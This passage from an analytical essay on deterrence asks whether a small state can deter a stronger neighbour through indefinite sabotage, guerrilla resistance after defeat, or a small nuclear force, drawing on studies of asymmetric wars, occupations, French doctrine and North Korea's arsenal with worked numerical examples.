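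The distinction puts the small country with the port at a disadvantage. Its saboteurs cause damage that the neighbour can mostly tolerate, so the neighbour doesn't need to pay for a perfect defence.

### A drain or an overhead

US spending on missile defence suggests that a rich state can treat lasting defence as a routine expense. The United States has spent over $500 billion in seven decades, an average of about $7 billion a year, and its Missile Defense Agency now receives about $10 billion a year. In the early 2000s the Heritage Foundation's *How to Interpret the CBO Report*, which argued for missile defence, put the cost of a layered system at $8 billion to $10 billion a year, or about 3 percent of the defence budget. The United States now spends a similar sum, which is about 1 percent of a much larger budget (own arithmetic), and has 44 interceptors against ICBMs. It is hard to argue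 that the expense forced it to change its policy towards any adversary.

Those who think an endless defence drains the stronger state can point out that strong states have refused to pay when defence cost too much relative to attack. The United States gave up Ronald Reagan's plan for a comprehensive shield after ten years and $30 billion. Guetlein has said that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work in the long run. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report drawing on Bloomberg, adds that Guetlein will not go ahead with space interceptors unless they are affordable.

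But a stronger side that refuses to pay for an endless defence is left exposed rather than worn down, and what it does next depends on the harm it faces. The threat of nuclear missiles may deter it from attacking at all, while it may simply put up with occasional sabotage.

The overhead reading is the stronger on whether a rich power can afford a permanent defence, but deterrence depends on whether that defence costs more than the attack would gain. At a discount rate of 4 percent, $5 billion a year without end has a present value of $125 billion (own arithmetic). The yearly payment is a tiny share of a $31 trillion output, yet $125 billion is more than most ports are worth. However, only the spending that the attack makes necessary counts, and a state that already guards against several enemies may need to add little to guard against one more.

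If each dollar the small country spends forces its adversary to spend ten, it would have to spend $500 million a year to impose that cost. That is $100 for each of its five million people (own arithmetic). They might be able to afford this, provided they still have incomes, workshops and someone to organise them after the invasion.

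## Whether a defeated side can go on hurting the victor

After an invasion, the neighbour may hold the small country's tax offices, workshops and barracks, and many of the people who could organise sabotage may be dead, in prison or abroad. Several peoples in roughly that position have still forced much stronger armies to withdraw since 1945. Others submitted and worked for the conqueror until another country's army drove it out.

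### Small stakes and short patience

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and had to concede defeat. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked why strong states kept losing this way. He pointed out that the insurgents could never have invaded France, or later the United States, and that both countries still had ample forces at home, but their governments had lost the political ability to send them.

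Mack's explanation starts from what each side has at stake. The war is total for people under occupation, because the enemy is already in their country, but limited for the stronger side, where nobody expects to be conquered. The stronger side's war therefore has to compete with welfare and other spending, and its conscripts want to know why they should die in it. American troops in Vietnam at the 1968 peak were less than a quarter of one percent of the US population, so the limit on their number was political.

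The insurgents inflict direct losses by killing soldiers and wrecking equipment. Mack thought these losses mattered only once they had indirect effects at home, such as higher taxes, a draft, quarrels within the government, and doubts about whether the war was right. Sending more troops increases all of these, but sending fewer leaves the garrisons spread thin and open to attack. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

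Algeria is a harder test of Mack's account than Vietnam, because many French people regarded it as part of France. In 1954 the interior minister declared that the only negotiation was war. French forces broke the nationalists' network in the capital in 1957, and the nationalists never regained the military initiative. France eventually had 400,000 men in the country, but it gave Algeria up in 1962. Mack's account can explain the withdrawal if the stakes that count are those of voters in mainland France, who would keep their homes whatever happened, rather than those of the settlers, who could lose theirs.

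Some writers thought that only democracies had this weakness. Mack disagreed because ruling elites also fight over resources. His example was Portugal, a dictatorship whose elite was divided over its wars in Africa. After he had finished the article, a coup overthrew that government in the spring of 1974, and Portugal soon left its African colonies. But the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 without such trouble at home, perhaps because the fighting ended so quickly.

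### Who wins unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubted that a state has little at stake just because it is strong. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed its hold on India, and so its empire, depended on the Cape. He also argued that if relative power determined resolve, and resolve determined who won, weaker sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950.

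He tested this on 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured a side's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and called a side strong if its power was at least ten times its opponent's. (In practice he halved the strong side's figure, since strong states have other commitments, and then required five to one.) Because he multiplied the two numbers, a country with only 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers counts as strong. The small country's neighbour has twenty times its population and, with an army in proportion, would have a ratio of 400 to one (own arithmetic).

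The stronger side won about 70 percent of these wars, but its record worsened steadily. The shares below are this report's own count of the outcomes in Arreguín-Toft's list of cases.

| Wars beginning in | Wars with a known outcome | Weaker side won or avoided defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 13% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 19% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 36% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 52% |

He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the last column overstates how often weaker sides got what they wanted. The column also includes weaker sides that won an open war, as Japan did against Russia in 1905. The table is therefore only indirect evidence about people who go on fighting after a defeat.

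Arreguín-Toft thought the outcome of these wars depended on whether both sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including the bombing of civilians. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side kept its full advantage and won 76 percent of the time. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time.

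Wars in which the two sides used different approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years against 2.7 for wars in which they used similar ones. Arreguín-Toft accepted that political pressure at home finally makes strong states leave. But he thought the pressure has this effect only when victory takes longer than expected, and that a poor choice of strategy causes the delay.

Putting his averages into the port example shows how much this could matter (own arithmetic). The port again earns the neighbour 3 a year and the discount rate is 4 percent, but the yearly loss now stays at 10 until the war ends. Each year there is a fixed chance that the war ends, either because the resistance collapses or because the neighbour leaves. If the war lasts 4.86 years on average and the neighbour leaves in 63 percent of cases, the port is worth about 35 to it and the losses come to 41, so it does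 better to stay at home. If the average is 2.69 years and the neighbour leaves in 24 percent of cases, the port is worth 59 and the losses come to only 24, so it gains by taking the port.

That would be good news for a small country that prepares for guerrilla war, but the 63 percent rests on only 22 wars (own count). The match of strategies also doesn't account for much of the weaker sides' recent success. They won or avoided defeat in 23 of the wars that began after 1949. Arreguín-Toft's list classes 12 of those, including Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, as same-approach wars, which the stronger side should usually have won (own count). He explains Algeria by saying that brutality can win a war and still lose the peace. Once French torture became public, it turned people in France against the war and renewed resistance in Algeria. This explanation is very close to Mack's.

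Another explanation for the trend is that armies changed. States routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, mainly blame the vehicles that armies acquired after the First World War. Troops who drive out from a base have less contact with local people than troops who move among them on foot, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. Without that knowledge, an army can't reward or punish the right people.

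Later work makes this look less simple. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016, though mechanised armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they struggle to tell them from insurgents. Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq and concluded that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how many vehicles they have. Both results are consistent with the idea that an occupier needs information, but they suggest that armies with vehicles may have other ways to get it, or may fail to get it for other reasons.

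### Holding a conquered country

The stronger side can win a war and still face resistance in the territory it occupies. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 completed occupations since 1815 and judged each by whether it secured the occupier's long-term interests at a cost those interests justified. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when people in West Germany and Japan feared the Soviet Union more than they resented the Americans.

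Edelstein argues that occupations need a long time to work, but that a long stay provokes nationalist resistance. Three things make the population more patient: a country so ruined that it needs the occupier's help, an outside enemy that both the occupier and the population fear, and a believable promise to leave. The neighbour that seizes the port would have none of these. The small country was doing well enough before the invasion, the neighbour is itself the enemy, and it means to stay.

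However, an occupation can fail without resistance having made it painful. Edelstein counts the 19-year US occupation of Haiti as a failure because the country was deteriorating when the Americans left. They left once they no longer saw a foreign threat there that justified staying. Edelstein also counts only occupiers that intended to hand the territory back. He leaves out annexations, colonies and the German occupation of France, because Germany planned to keep control. His sample therefore excludes states like the neighbour, which conquer territory in order to keep it.

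However, the best-known study of conquerors of that kind, Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), concludes that a ruthless invader can exploit a conquered industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Liberman examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire, Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe and the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in the 1920s. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) describes his answer to the title question as a limited yes, because he claims only that invaders can use the captured economy for their own ends.

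Germany's occupation of Western Europe is the strongest of his cases against the small country. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than Germany spent on it, and France paid. There was sabotage, and some people joined the resistance at great risk, but factories and railways went on working for Germany, and armies from outside ended the occupation. Mack, whose theory favours the insurgent, agreed that most people in the occupied countries thought surrender better than resistance until the war turned against Germany.

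Liberman thinks modern societies are especially vulnerable to a conqueror who combines threats of force with offers of food. A family that grows its own food in the hills can hold out against both, but a city household needs wages, shops and electricity, and whoever controls these can make its daily life depend on obedience. The port is full of such households. The small country's wealth would help pay for weapons before the war, but it would also make its people easier to control afterwards.

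Liberman's conclusion covers invaders willing to repress opposition and punish refusal, so it applies less to a government whose voters or allies would object to those methods. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the German government told workers there to strike and supported them with newly printed money. The strikes hurt both sides, and Germany called them off after about eight months, when its currency had collapsed. Even this unarmed resistance depended on money from outside the occupied area.

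Much therefore depends on what the small country's neighbour wants and what it is willing to do. If it wants a friendly local government and expects to leave, Edelstein's cases suggest that it will probably fail. If it wants the port's income and will do whatever is needed to get it, the German occupation of Western Europe is a closer comparison. But that occupation lasted only four years, less than the average guerrilla war in Arreguín-Toft's list, so it is weak evidence about resistance over decades.

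### Lasting, hurting and changing policy

In Vietnam, the resistance lasted, hurt the stronger country at home, and changed that country's policy, but these things did not happen at the same time. People who cite Vietnam and Afghanistan as proof that the weak can outlast the strong often fail to distinguish between these three outcomes.

According to Arreguín-Toft, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. The North responded by cutting back the fighting in the south, pulling some of its troops across the border and waiting for American opinion to end the war. Its campaign survived partly because it reduced the harm it inflicted. A defeated side may therefore find it hard to carry out a threat of steady, indefinite damage, since its fighters may need long quiet periods to stay alive.

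The harm that mattered most in America had come the year before, in the Tet offensive of 1968, when communist forces attacked across South Vietnam and suffered a heavy military defeat. Mack nevertheless considered it the turning point of the war. President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again, and Washington refused a request for another 200,000 men. The withdrawal took until 1973, and about 58,000 Americans died in the war.

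The Soviet army fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and lost about 15,000 soldiers. The Soviet press could not report the war freely and voters could not remove the government, but the Soviet Union still withdrew, which supports Mack's view that closed regimes are not immune. The American war there lasted from 2001 to 2021 and killed about 2,400 American service members, or about 8 for every million Americans. The United States withdrew even though the death rate in Vietnam had been about 300 per million, roughly forty times as high (own arithmetic).

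A stronger side may leave without having suffered much. By the end, staying in Afghanistan gained the United States little that its leaders valued, so a modest yearly loss was enough to outweigh it. This is encouraging for people resisting an occupier that no longer has a clear reason to stay. It helps much less with deterrence, because a neighbour that earned a good income from a port it had seized would leave only after a larger loss. The Taliban also spent twenty years out of power, which many governments would not willingly accept even if they expected to win in the end.

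Resistance can last for decades and still fail. The Murids, Muslim mountain peoples of the Caucasus, fought the Russian empire from 1830 to 1859. They raided its forts and retreated into the forest before it could strike back, but they were eventually defeated. The outcome of such wars is a separate question from whether the prospect of them has ever deterred an invader.

### Sanctuary, supply and being watched

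The Murids lost after the Russians cut down the forests of Chechnya, thousands of trees at a time. This let Russian heavy artillery get within range of the mountain strongholds. Arreguín-Toft holds that guerrillas need a population that will feed, inform and replace them, and a place where the stronger army can't reach them. That place may be a forest, a swamp, or land across a border that the enemy won't cross.

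Open borders greatly helped the weaker side in Vietnam and Afghanistan. North Vietnam was a state with a regular army, supplied by the Soviet Union and China, and it moved men and weapons south through Laos and Cambodia. The Afghans who fought the Soviet army had bases in Pakistan and American weapons, and the Taliban later took refuge in Pakistan too. All three had supplies or refuge from abroad, but the small country's population might be cut off from both if the neighbour seized the coast and sealed the land frontier.

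Arreguín-Toft checked whether outside support explained his results. Among weaker sides that received none, those in wars where the two sides used different approaches were still three times as likely to win as those in wars where both used the same approach, so outside support is not the whole explanation. But his test covered help short of fighting, such as weapons or money. It does not show that guerrillas can survive without a refuge, because a side that gets no weapons from abroad may still have mountains to hide in.

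Fighters with no forests or friendly border to retreat to can still hide among their neighbours. Mack noted that a city's anonymity protects urban guerrillas. That protection lasts only while the occupier cannot identify them, so the ability to watch everyone would make the greatest difference here. A conqueror with that ability could follow a saboteur home, find out whom he had met that month, and arrest them all without punishing the rest of the street. If Lyall and Wilson are right about why modern armies do badly against insurgents, this surveillance would remove the main cause.

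The Phoenix programme in South Vietnam used special intelligence to find and destroy the leadership of the communist guerrillas, often by killing its members. Arreguín-Toft calls it the most successful American initiative of the war, and a later Vietnamese foreign minister admitted that it had wiped out many of the guerrillas' bases in the south. The survivors retreated to a sanctuary in Cambodia. With the same intelligence and a closed border, the Americans might have ended the guerrilla campaign, although North Vietnam's regular army would have remained.

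In the port example, watching everyone would raise the yearly chance that the resistance dies out. If that chance rose from 10 to 50 percent, the present value of the neighbour's losses would fall from 71 to 19 (own arithmetic). Surveillance would do less against open resistance. If all the dockworkers worked slowly in plain view, the neighbour would still have to decide whether to starve them, pay them more or bring in others. Surveillance also wouldn't reach fighters, money or weapons that were abroad before the invasion. A small country that expects such a neighbour would need to place much of its means of retaliation abroad while it is still at peace.

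## One large blow instead: small nuclear forces against large ones

The harm from sabotage builds up over years, but a country with a few nuclear weapons can threaten to do most of its harm in an afternoon. In the port example, a neighbour with a discount rate of 4 percent counts the twenty years of sabotage as a loss of 82, while one with a rate of 20 percent counts them as only 29. A single blow with the same undiscounted total of 120, falling a year after the invasion, counts as 115 at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one (own arithmetic). Discounting does not reduce a blow that falls in the same week as the invasion.

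The neighbour cannot undo the loss of a city by improving its defences later, so better defences help only if it has them before it attacks. A patient neighbour may therefore wait until it can find the small country's weapons or shoot them down.

The weapons therefore have to survive any attack the neighbour makes first. Strategists call nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack a second strike. Kristensen and Korda (2026) suggest in *World nuclear forces* that the wish to maintain a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernising their arsenals.

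Minimum deterrence is the view that a fairly small force is enough to deter an attack, provided some of it survives a first strike, and that each additional warhead adds little. A weaker state can afford such a force. The opposing view is that deterrence between nuclear rivals is delicate and requires large arsenals that could do intolerable damage even after a first strike.

### Deterring the strong by the weak

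France developed the best-known version of the argument. In May 1956 Colonel Pierre Gallois explained it to Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of power. According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne, vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024), Gallois had worked at NATO headquarters on plans to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies with nuclear weapons. His idea became known as *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak.

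De Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and announced a French strike force in November 1959, before France had tested a bomb. Fried explains in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* that de Gaulle no longer trusted the American promise to defend France, because the Soviet Union could now strike back at the United States. In 1963 de Gaulle said that "deterrence is proportional to the stake," meaning that France needed only to threaten more harm than it was worth to the Soviet Union, not to match Soviet power.

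Gallois thought that even on the most pessimistic assumptions, French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities, and that taking France was not worth losing them. General Lucien Poirier later developed the idea into a theory in which an aggressor compares what it hopes to gain with what it risks.

The earlier condition for deterrence covers this case, with *G* the aggressor's gain, *F* the cost of the fighting and *p* the chance of retaliation. Let *n* be the number of cities the aggressor can expect to lose if retaliation comes, and *V* the value it places on each. It refrains when

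*G* < *F* + *pnV*

The aggressor's arsenal does not appear in the condition, which is why the doctrine appeals to weaker states. But an aggressor with a larger arsenal may still lower *n* by destroying more of the weaker side's weapons, or lower *p* by making the weaker side afraid to use them.

Suppose the small country has 20 nuclear warheads. A surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of them, and half of the rest would get through the neighbour's defences, so the neighbour can expect to lose one city if the small country retaliates. Suppose also that the neighbour values a city at 2,000, the port at 100 and its losses in the fighting at 20. It will then not attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 4 percent. When the threat was sabotage, the chance had to be above two-thirds. If the neighbour wants the whole country and values it at 1,000, the threshold rises to 49 percent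 (own arithmetic).

Two forces of 20 warheads can both be expected to destroy one city on average, yet differ in how likely they are to destroy none. If each warhead has a separate 5 percent chance of surviving and getting through, there is a 36 percent chance that none does. If all 20 are on one submarine, there is a 90 percent chance that the neighbour sinks it first and none gets through, and a 10 percent chance that about ten do (own arithmetic). A government that compares only averages would treat the two forces alike, but one that dreads losing any city at all would fear the separate warheads more. France, which has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since the 1970s, relies on the submarine being much harder to find than the one in this example.

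The usual objection is that carrying out the threat would be suicide. Once the neighbour has taken the port, the small country still has its cities, and it would lose them if it destroyed one of the neighbour's. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) describes how South Africa faced this problem after secretly building six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. The government planned to reveal them in stages if Soviet-backed forces invaded, ending with a threat to use them on the battlefield. Its leaders never agreed on what to do if the threat failed. One official thought the country should then surrender, because using the bombs would be a "suicidal act" and give the Soviet Union an excuse to reply with its own.

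The objection is strongest when the prize is small. The neighbour would leave the port alone if it saw even a 4 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, but it may think the chance is lower than that, because the small country's government would be sacrificing its cities over a port. If the neighbour set out to destroy the country, the government would have much less left to protect by holding back. "Proportional to the stake" therefore has two meanings. The harm must exceed what the aggressor stands to gain, and the defender must have enough at stake to make the threat believable.

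An aggressor can exploit the second meaning by taking only things that nobody would start a nuclear war over. Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* says that NATO debated this danger up to the early 1960s and then replaced its doctrine of massive retaliation with flexible response. France instead keeps the definition of its vital interests vague, so that an aggressor can't be sure how far it can safely go. The president may also order a single nuclear warning strike before any larger attack, and France says it would not repeat the warning.

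In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and said that France would no longer publish their number. He also opened the way to stationing nuclear-capable aircraft in allied countries. More warheads raise *n*, but they do little to change the chance that France would risk Paris for Warsaw. Poland has the same reason to doubt France that de Gaulle had to doubt the United States. Aircraft on Polish soil might make France's promise more believable, although the French president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

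### How much harm is enough

Gallois spoke of ten cities, but many strategists have thought fewer would be enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. A Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, thought the prospect of losing one or two big cities would make the United States pause. Among Indian strategists considering how to deter China, one wanted to be able to hit five cities, another thought three might be enough, and K. Subrahmanyam believed even one bomb on one city would be unacceptable.

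Boyd tried to settle the matter for the United States using revealed preference, the method by which economists infer what people want from what they buy. Boyd applied it to the measures American governments have taken to avoid even one nuclear explosion. They put radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and about 1,400 at American ports. They paid for missile defences against states with very few missiles, and in 2003 they invaded Iraq partly because they feared it would get the bomb. Boyd concluded that any state able to set off one nuclear bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States from attacking it with nuclear weapons or coercing it with nuclear threats.

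The measures show that American leaders greatly fear a nuclear explosion, but not that they would give up anything to avoid one. A government that installs detectors pays a modest sum to reduce a risk and gives up little else. If it spends $10 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it values avoiding one attack at $2 trillion or more (own arithmetic). A government that expected to lose more than that by holding back might still accept the risk. Boyd considers this objection and finds it hard to believe that leaders could hold such different attitudes to nuclear terrorism and nuclear war. But the attitudes are compatible if the stakes in a war are far higher.

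Kennedy's decision not to strike first during the Berlin crisis of 1961 is better evidence, because holding back carried a risk. He considered a plan for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces when satellites had found only eight Soviet ICBMs. According to Boyd, he was not confident that the strike would destroy all of them, and he did not order it. The case does not prove that eight missiles were enough to deter him, because the Soviet Union also had bombers and shorter-range missiles that could devastate Western Europe, and Kennedy had other ways of defending West Berlin.

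The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that the possible loss of one city is enough to deter an adversary, since governments in the two world wars took gambles that risked far more. Another critic, Ward Wilson, argues that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the Soviet Union had declared war on it, and that the atomic bombings merely continued a campaign that had already burned most of Japan's large cities. Boyd replies that both arguments depend on events seven decades old. The leaders of 1914 could also hope that their gamble would succeed, while a leader who expects a missile to hit the capital within the hour has much less reason to hope.

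Nobody has yet had to choose between a valuable prize and the near-certain loss of a city to a nuclear bomb, so how many cities a small force must threaten to deter an attack remains a matter of judgement. Threatening one city is probably more than enough to protect a port, but it may not be enough when the stronger side thinks its survival depends on attacking.

### Whether a larger arsenal still gives an advantage

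The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that having more nuclear weapons helps a state in a crisis, even against an opponent that could retaliate with a few surviving weapons. He reasons that the state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so can push harder. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he compared how states fared in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted.

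Suppose two states each have a stake of 5 in a crisis. A nuclear war would do 90 in damage to the weaker state but only 20 to the stronger, because the stronger could destroy most of its opponent's weapons first. The stronger state would then accept up to a 25 percent risk of war rather than back down, and the weaker only about 6 percent. But if the weaker state is defending its independence, which it values at 80, it would accept up to 89 percent (own arithmetic). Superiority therefore gives the stronger side an advantage when the stakes are similar, but that advantage can disappear when the weaker side has much more at stake.

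Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, also from 2013. They examined more than 200 cases in which one state threatened force to make another give something up, and found that demands from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than demands from others. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this purpose because they can't seize a port, and because using them would hurt the state making the demand so badly that few demands are worth it.

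Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only compellent threats, while Kroenig counted crises, including those in which a state got what it wanted by keeping things as they were. His evidence comes from only about 20 crises, many of them between the United States and the Soviet Union, so judging a few outcomes differently could change his result.

If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the small country could more easily use a bomb to keep its neighbour out of the port than to make it leave. Kroenig argues, though, that a neighbour that expects to destroy nearly all the small country's warheads may be willing to test it. Even if the larger arsenal gave no advantage, a neighbour that believed it did might start a crisis that neither side could control. Boyd similarly warns that American leaders' confidence in their own forces might lead them to underestimate the risk of retaliation.

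### North Korea

North Korea has a small, poor economy, and its main adversary for more than seventy years has been the United States. In January 2026, North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90, according to Kristensen and Korda. They also put the number of US warheads available for use at about 3,700, roughly 60 times as many as North Korea had assembled.

Other estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary widely. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that President Trump said in August 2026 that the country had 57 nuclear weapons, and that South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament the next day that the number was usually put at 80 to 120. Ahn later said he had been citing a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear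 weapons* (2026). Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 127 to 150, which Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses based on the country's production of nuclear material. The estimates may differ partly because some count weapons that North Korea could build as well as those it has built.

North Korea's arsenal will probably grow. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* quotes the head of American military intelligence as saying in April 2026 that the country was probably building another uranium enrichment plant. Each weapon may also be very powerful. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts the yield of North Korea's largest test, in 2017, at 100 to 370 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

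Uncertainty about how many weapons it has helps North Korea, because an attacker that doesn't know how many there were can't be sure it has found them all. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of the weapons would leave about 3 out of 57, or 7 or 8 out of 150. To leave fewer than one on average, it would have to destroy more than 98 percent of the smaller arsenal or more than 99 percent of the larger one (own arithmetic).

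Some analysts doubted that North Korea's early arsenal protected it. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser, thought it fell well short of a credible deterrent because the country had not shown that it could make a warhead small enough for a missile or bring one safely back through the atmosphere. Boyd replied that the United States was already afraid that North Korea would give a bomb to terrorists, who would have no missiles. North Korea has since tested several ICBMs. The United States has 44 interceptors against such missiles, enough to engage only 11 warheads if it fires four at each (own arithmetic). North Korea's shorter-range missiles can also reach Seoul and Tokyo.

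These weapons surely make an American attack less attractive, but it is hard to say how much of the restraint they explain. The United States also did not invade between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and, from 1961, a defence treaty with China, and another war would have gained the United States too little to justify the losses.

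### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air rather than use the bomb. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain this restraint.

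One explanation is that the United States was much less able to win an atomic war than its monopoly on the bomb suggests. It had only 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously hinder the Soviet army's advance into Western Europe.

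That army provides another explanation. The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but it could have occupied much of Western Europe, which the United States was spending heavily to rebuild. If the threat of occupation held American leaders back, they were afraid of retaliation, and the case supports the broader claim that a weaker side can deter a stronger one by threatening something the stronger side values, even without nuclear weapons of its own.

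The United States may also have refrained from attacking during its nuclear monopoly for reasons unrelated to Soviet retaliation. It had sent most of its wartime forces home, and its public had little desire for another war. President Harry Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children. Many Americans believed that their country did not start wars. Some officials expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did, so they saw no need to hurry. It was also unclear what the United States would do with a defeated Soviet Union, which it would have had to occupy or leave in ruins.

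These explanations can all be partly true, and four years is too short a record to tell them apart. In the condition for deterrence, they imply that *G* was small or *F* was large, so the Americans would not have attacked even if *p* had been zero. It is therefore risky to credit a small nuclear force with every year in which a stronger state leaves its owner alone. The small country's neighbour may be different, because it openly wants the port and expects to take it with little loss.

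### Adding an indefinite threat to a nuclear force

A threat of indefinite retaliation can make a nuclear force harder to disarm. Boyd points out that after a first strike, a country could wait weeks or months, build a crude bomb from whatever nuclear material remained and send it by boat. Discussions of a first strike often assume instead that retaliation must come at once and by missile. China has roughly 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so China has enough for about 225 bombs (own arithmetic). Destroying its missiles would therefore not remove every means of retaliating.

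Boyd admits that building and delivering such a bomb after an attack would be difficult. The attacker would search every ship, but it could not keep up its most intense searches for long, and the victim could wait. Suppose the neighbour's first strike destroys all 20 of the small country's warheads, but the small country, if it tries, has a 2 percent chance each year of destroying a city with a hidden bomb. If each city is worth 2,000, the neighbour's expected loss is 40 a year. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a 10 percent chance each year that the effort ends, the present value of that loss is 286. The neighbour would still be deterred from taking the port if it thought there was more than a 28 percent chance that the small country would try (own arithmetic).

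The threat of endless sabotage can also apply to attacks too small for a nuclear threat to be believable. The neighbour may be certain that nobody would destroy a city over a customs post, but could easily believe that local people would cut power lines over one. The nuclear force might then protect the saboteurs by making the neighbour afraid to respond with massacres.

Sabotage alone can't replace the large blow. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss would have to be 80 a year to equal the loss of one city worth 2,000 (own arithmetic). That is more than thirteen times the six a year expected from the saboteurs, who would have to keep up the higher rate under occupation. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on endless resistance could probably still make a port not worth holding, but it could no longer threaten a loss as large as that of a city.

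## Whether the weaker side would carry out the threat

In the port example, the neighbour will refrain from invading only if it puts the chance of sustained sabotage above two-thirds. That is a lot to expect of a country that has already lost the war, because sabotage will not undo the invasion and will bring arrests, curfews and perhaps executions. After the fighting ends, people who swore never to submit may decide to keep their jobs rather than resist.

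### Reasoning back from the last move

Game theorists draw this situation as a tree with two steps. The neighbour either takes the port or leaves it alone. If it takes the port, the small country either submits or retaliates. Suppose the small country loses 100 if the port is taken, and another 60 in reprisals and lost income if it retaliates for twenty years. As before, the port is worth 100 to the neighbour, which would lose 20 from the war and 120 from the sabotage. Without discounting, the outcomes are as follows (own arithmetic).

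| What happens | Neighbour | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour leaves the port alone | 0 | 0 |
| It takes the port and the small country submits | 80 | −100 |
| It takes the port and the small country retaliates | −40 | −160 |

Once the port has fallen, the small country prefers a payoff of −100 to one of −160, so it submits. The neighbour can predict this, so it attacks.

The threat would pass a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. Suppose the small country plans to retaliate if attacked, and the neighbour therefore plans to stay at home. The small country loses nothing by planning to retaliate, because it never has to do so. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection. It requires the players' plans to be best replies to each other in every part of the game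 that could stand as a game of its own, including parts they never expect to reach. The period after an invasion is such a part, and retaliating is not the small country's best choice there. Selten's standard is met only if the neighbour plans to attack and the small country plans to submit.

The tree assumes that retaliation recovers nothing. If resistance might make the neighbour leave, the small country expects to gain by fighting on whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent (own calculation). In Arreguín-Toft's wars, weaker sides won 63 percent of the time when the two sides used different kinds of strategy, so a population with terrain suited to guerrilla war might reasonably keep fighting. The weaker side has the least reason to carry out a threat that is purely to punish.

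### Why "for ever" makes it harder

A resistance movement has to decide every year whether to keep retaliating, whereas a government with nuclear weapons may have to decide only once whether to carry out its threat. Before long, the people deciding for the movement will not be the ones who made the threat. If the leadership changes every five years and each new set of leaders has an 80 percent chance of carrying on, the campaign has a 41 percent chance of continuing after 20 years and an 11 percent chance after 50 (own arithmetic). A leader who was a child at the time of the invasion inherits the burden of the promise when keeping it can no longer prevent anything.

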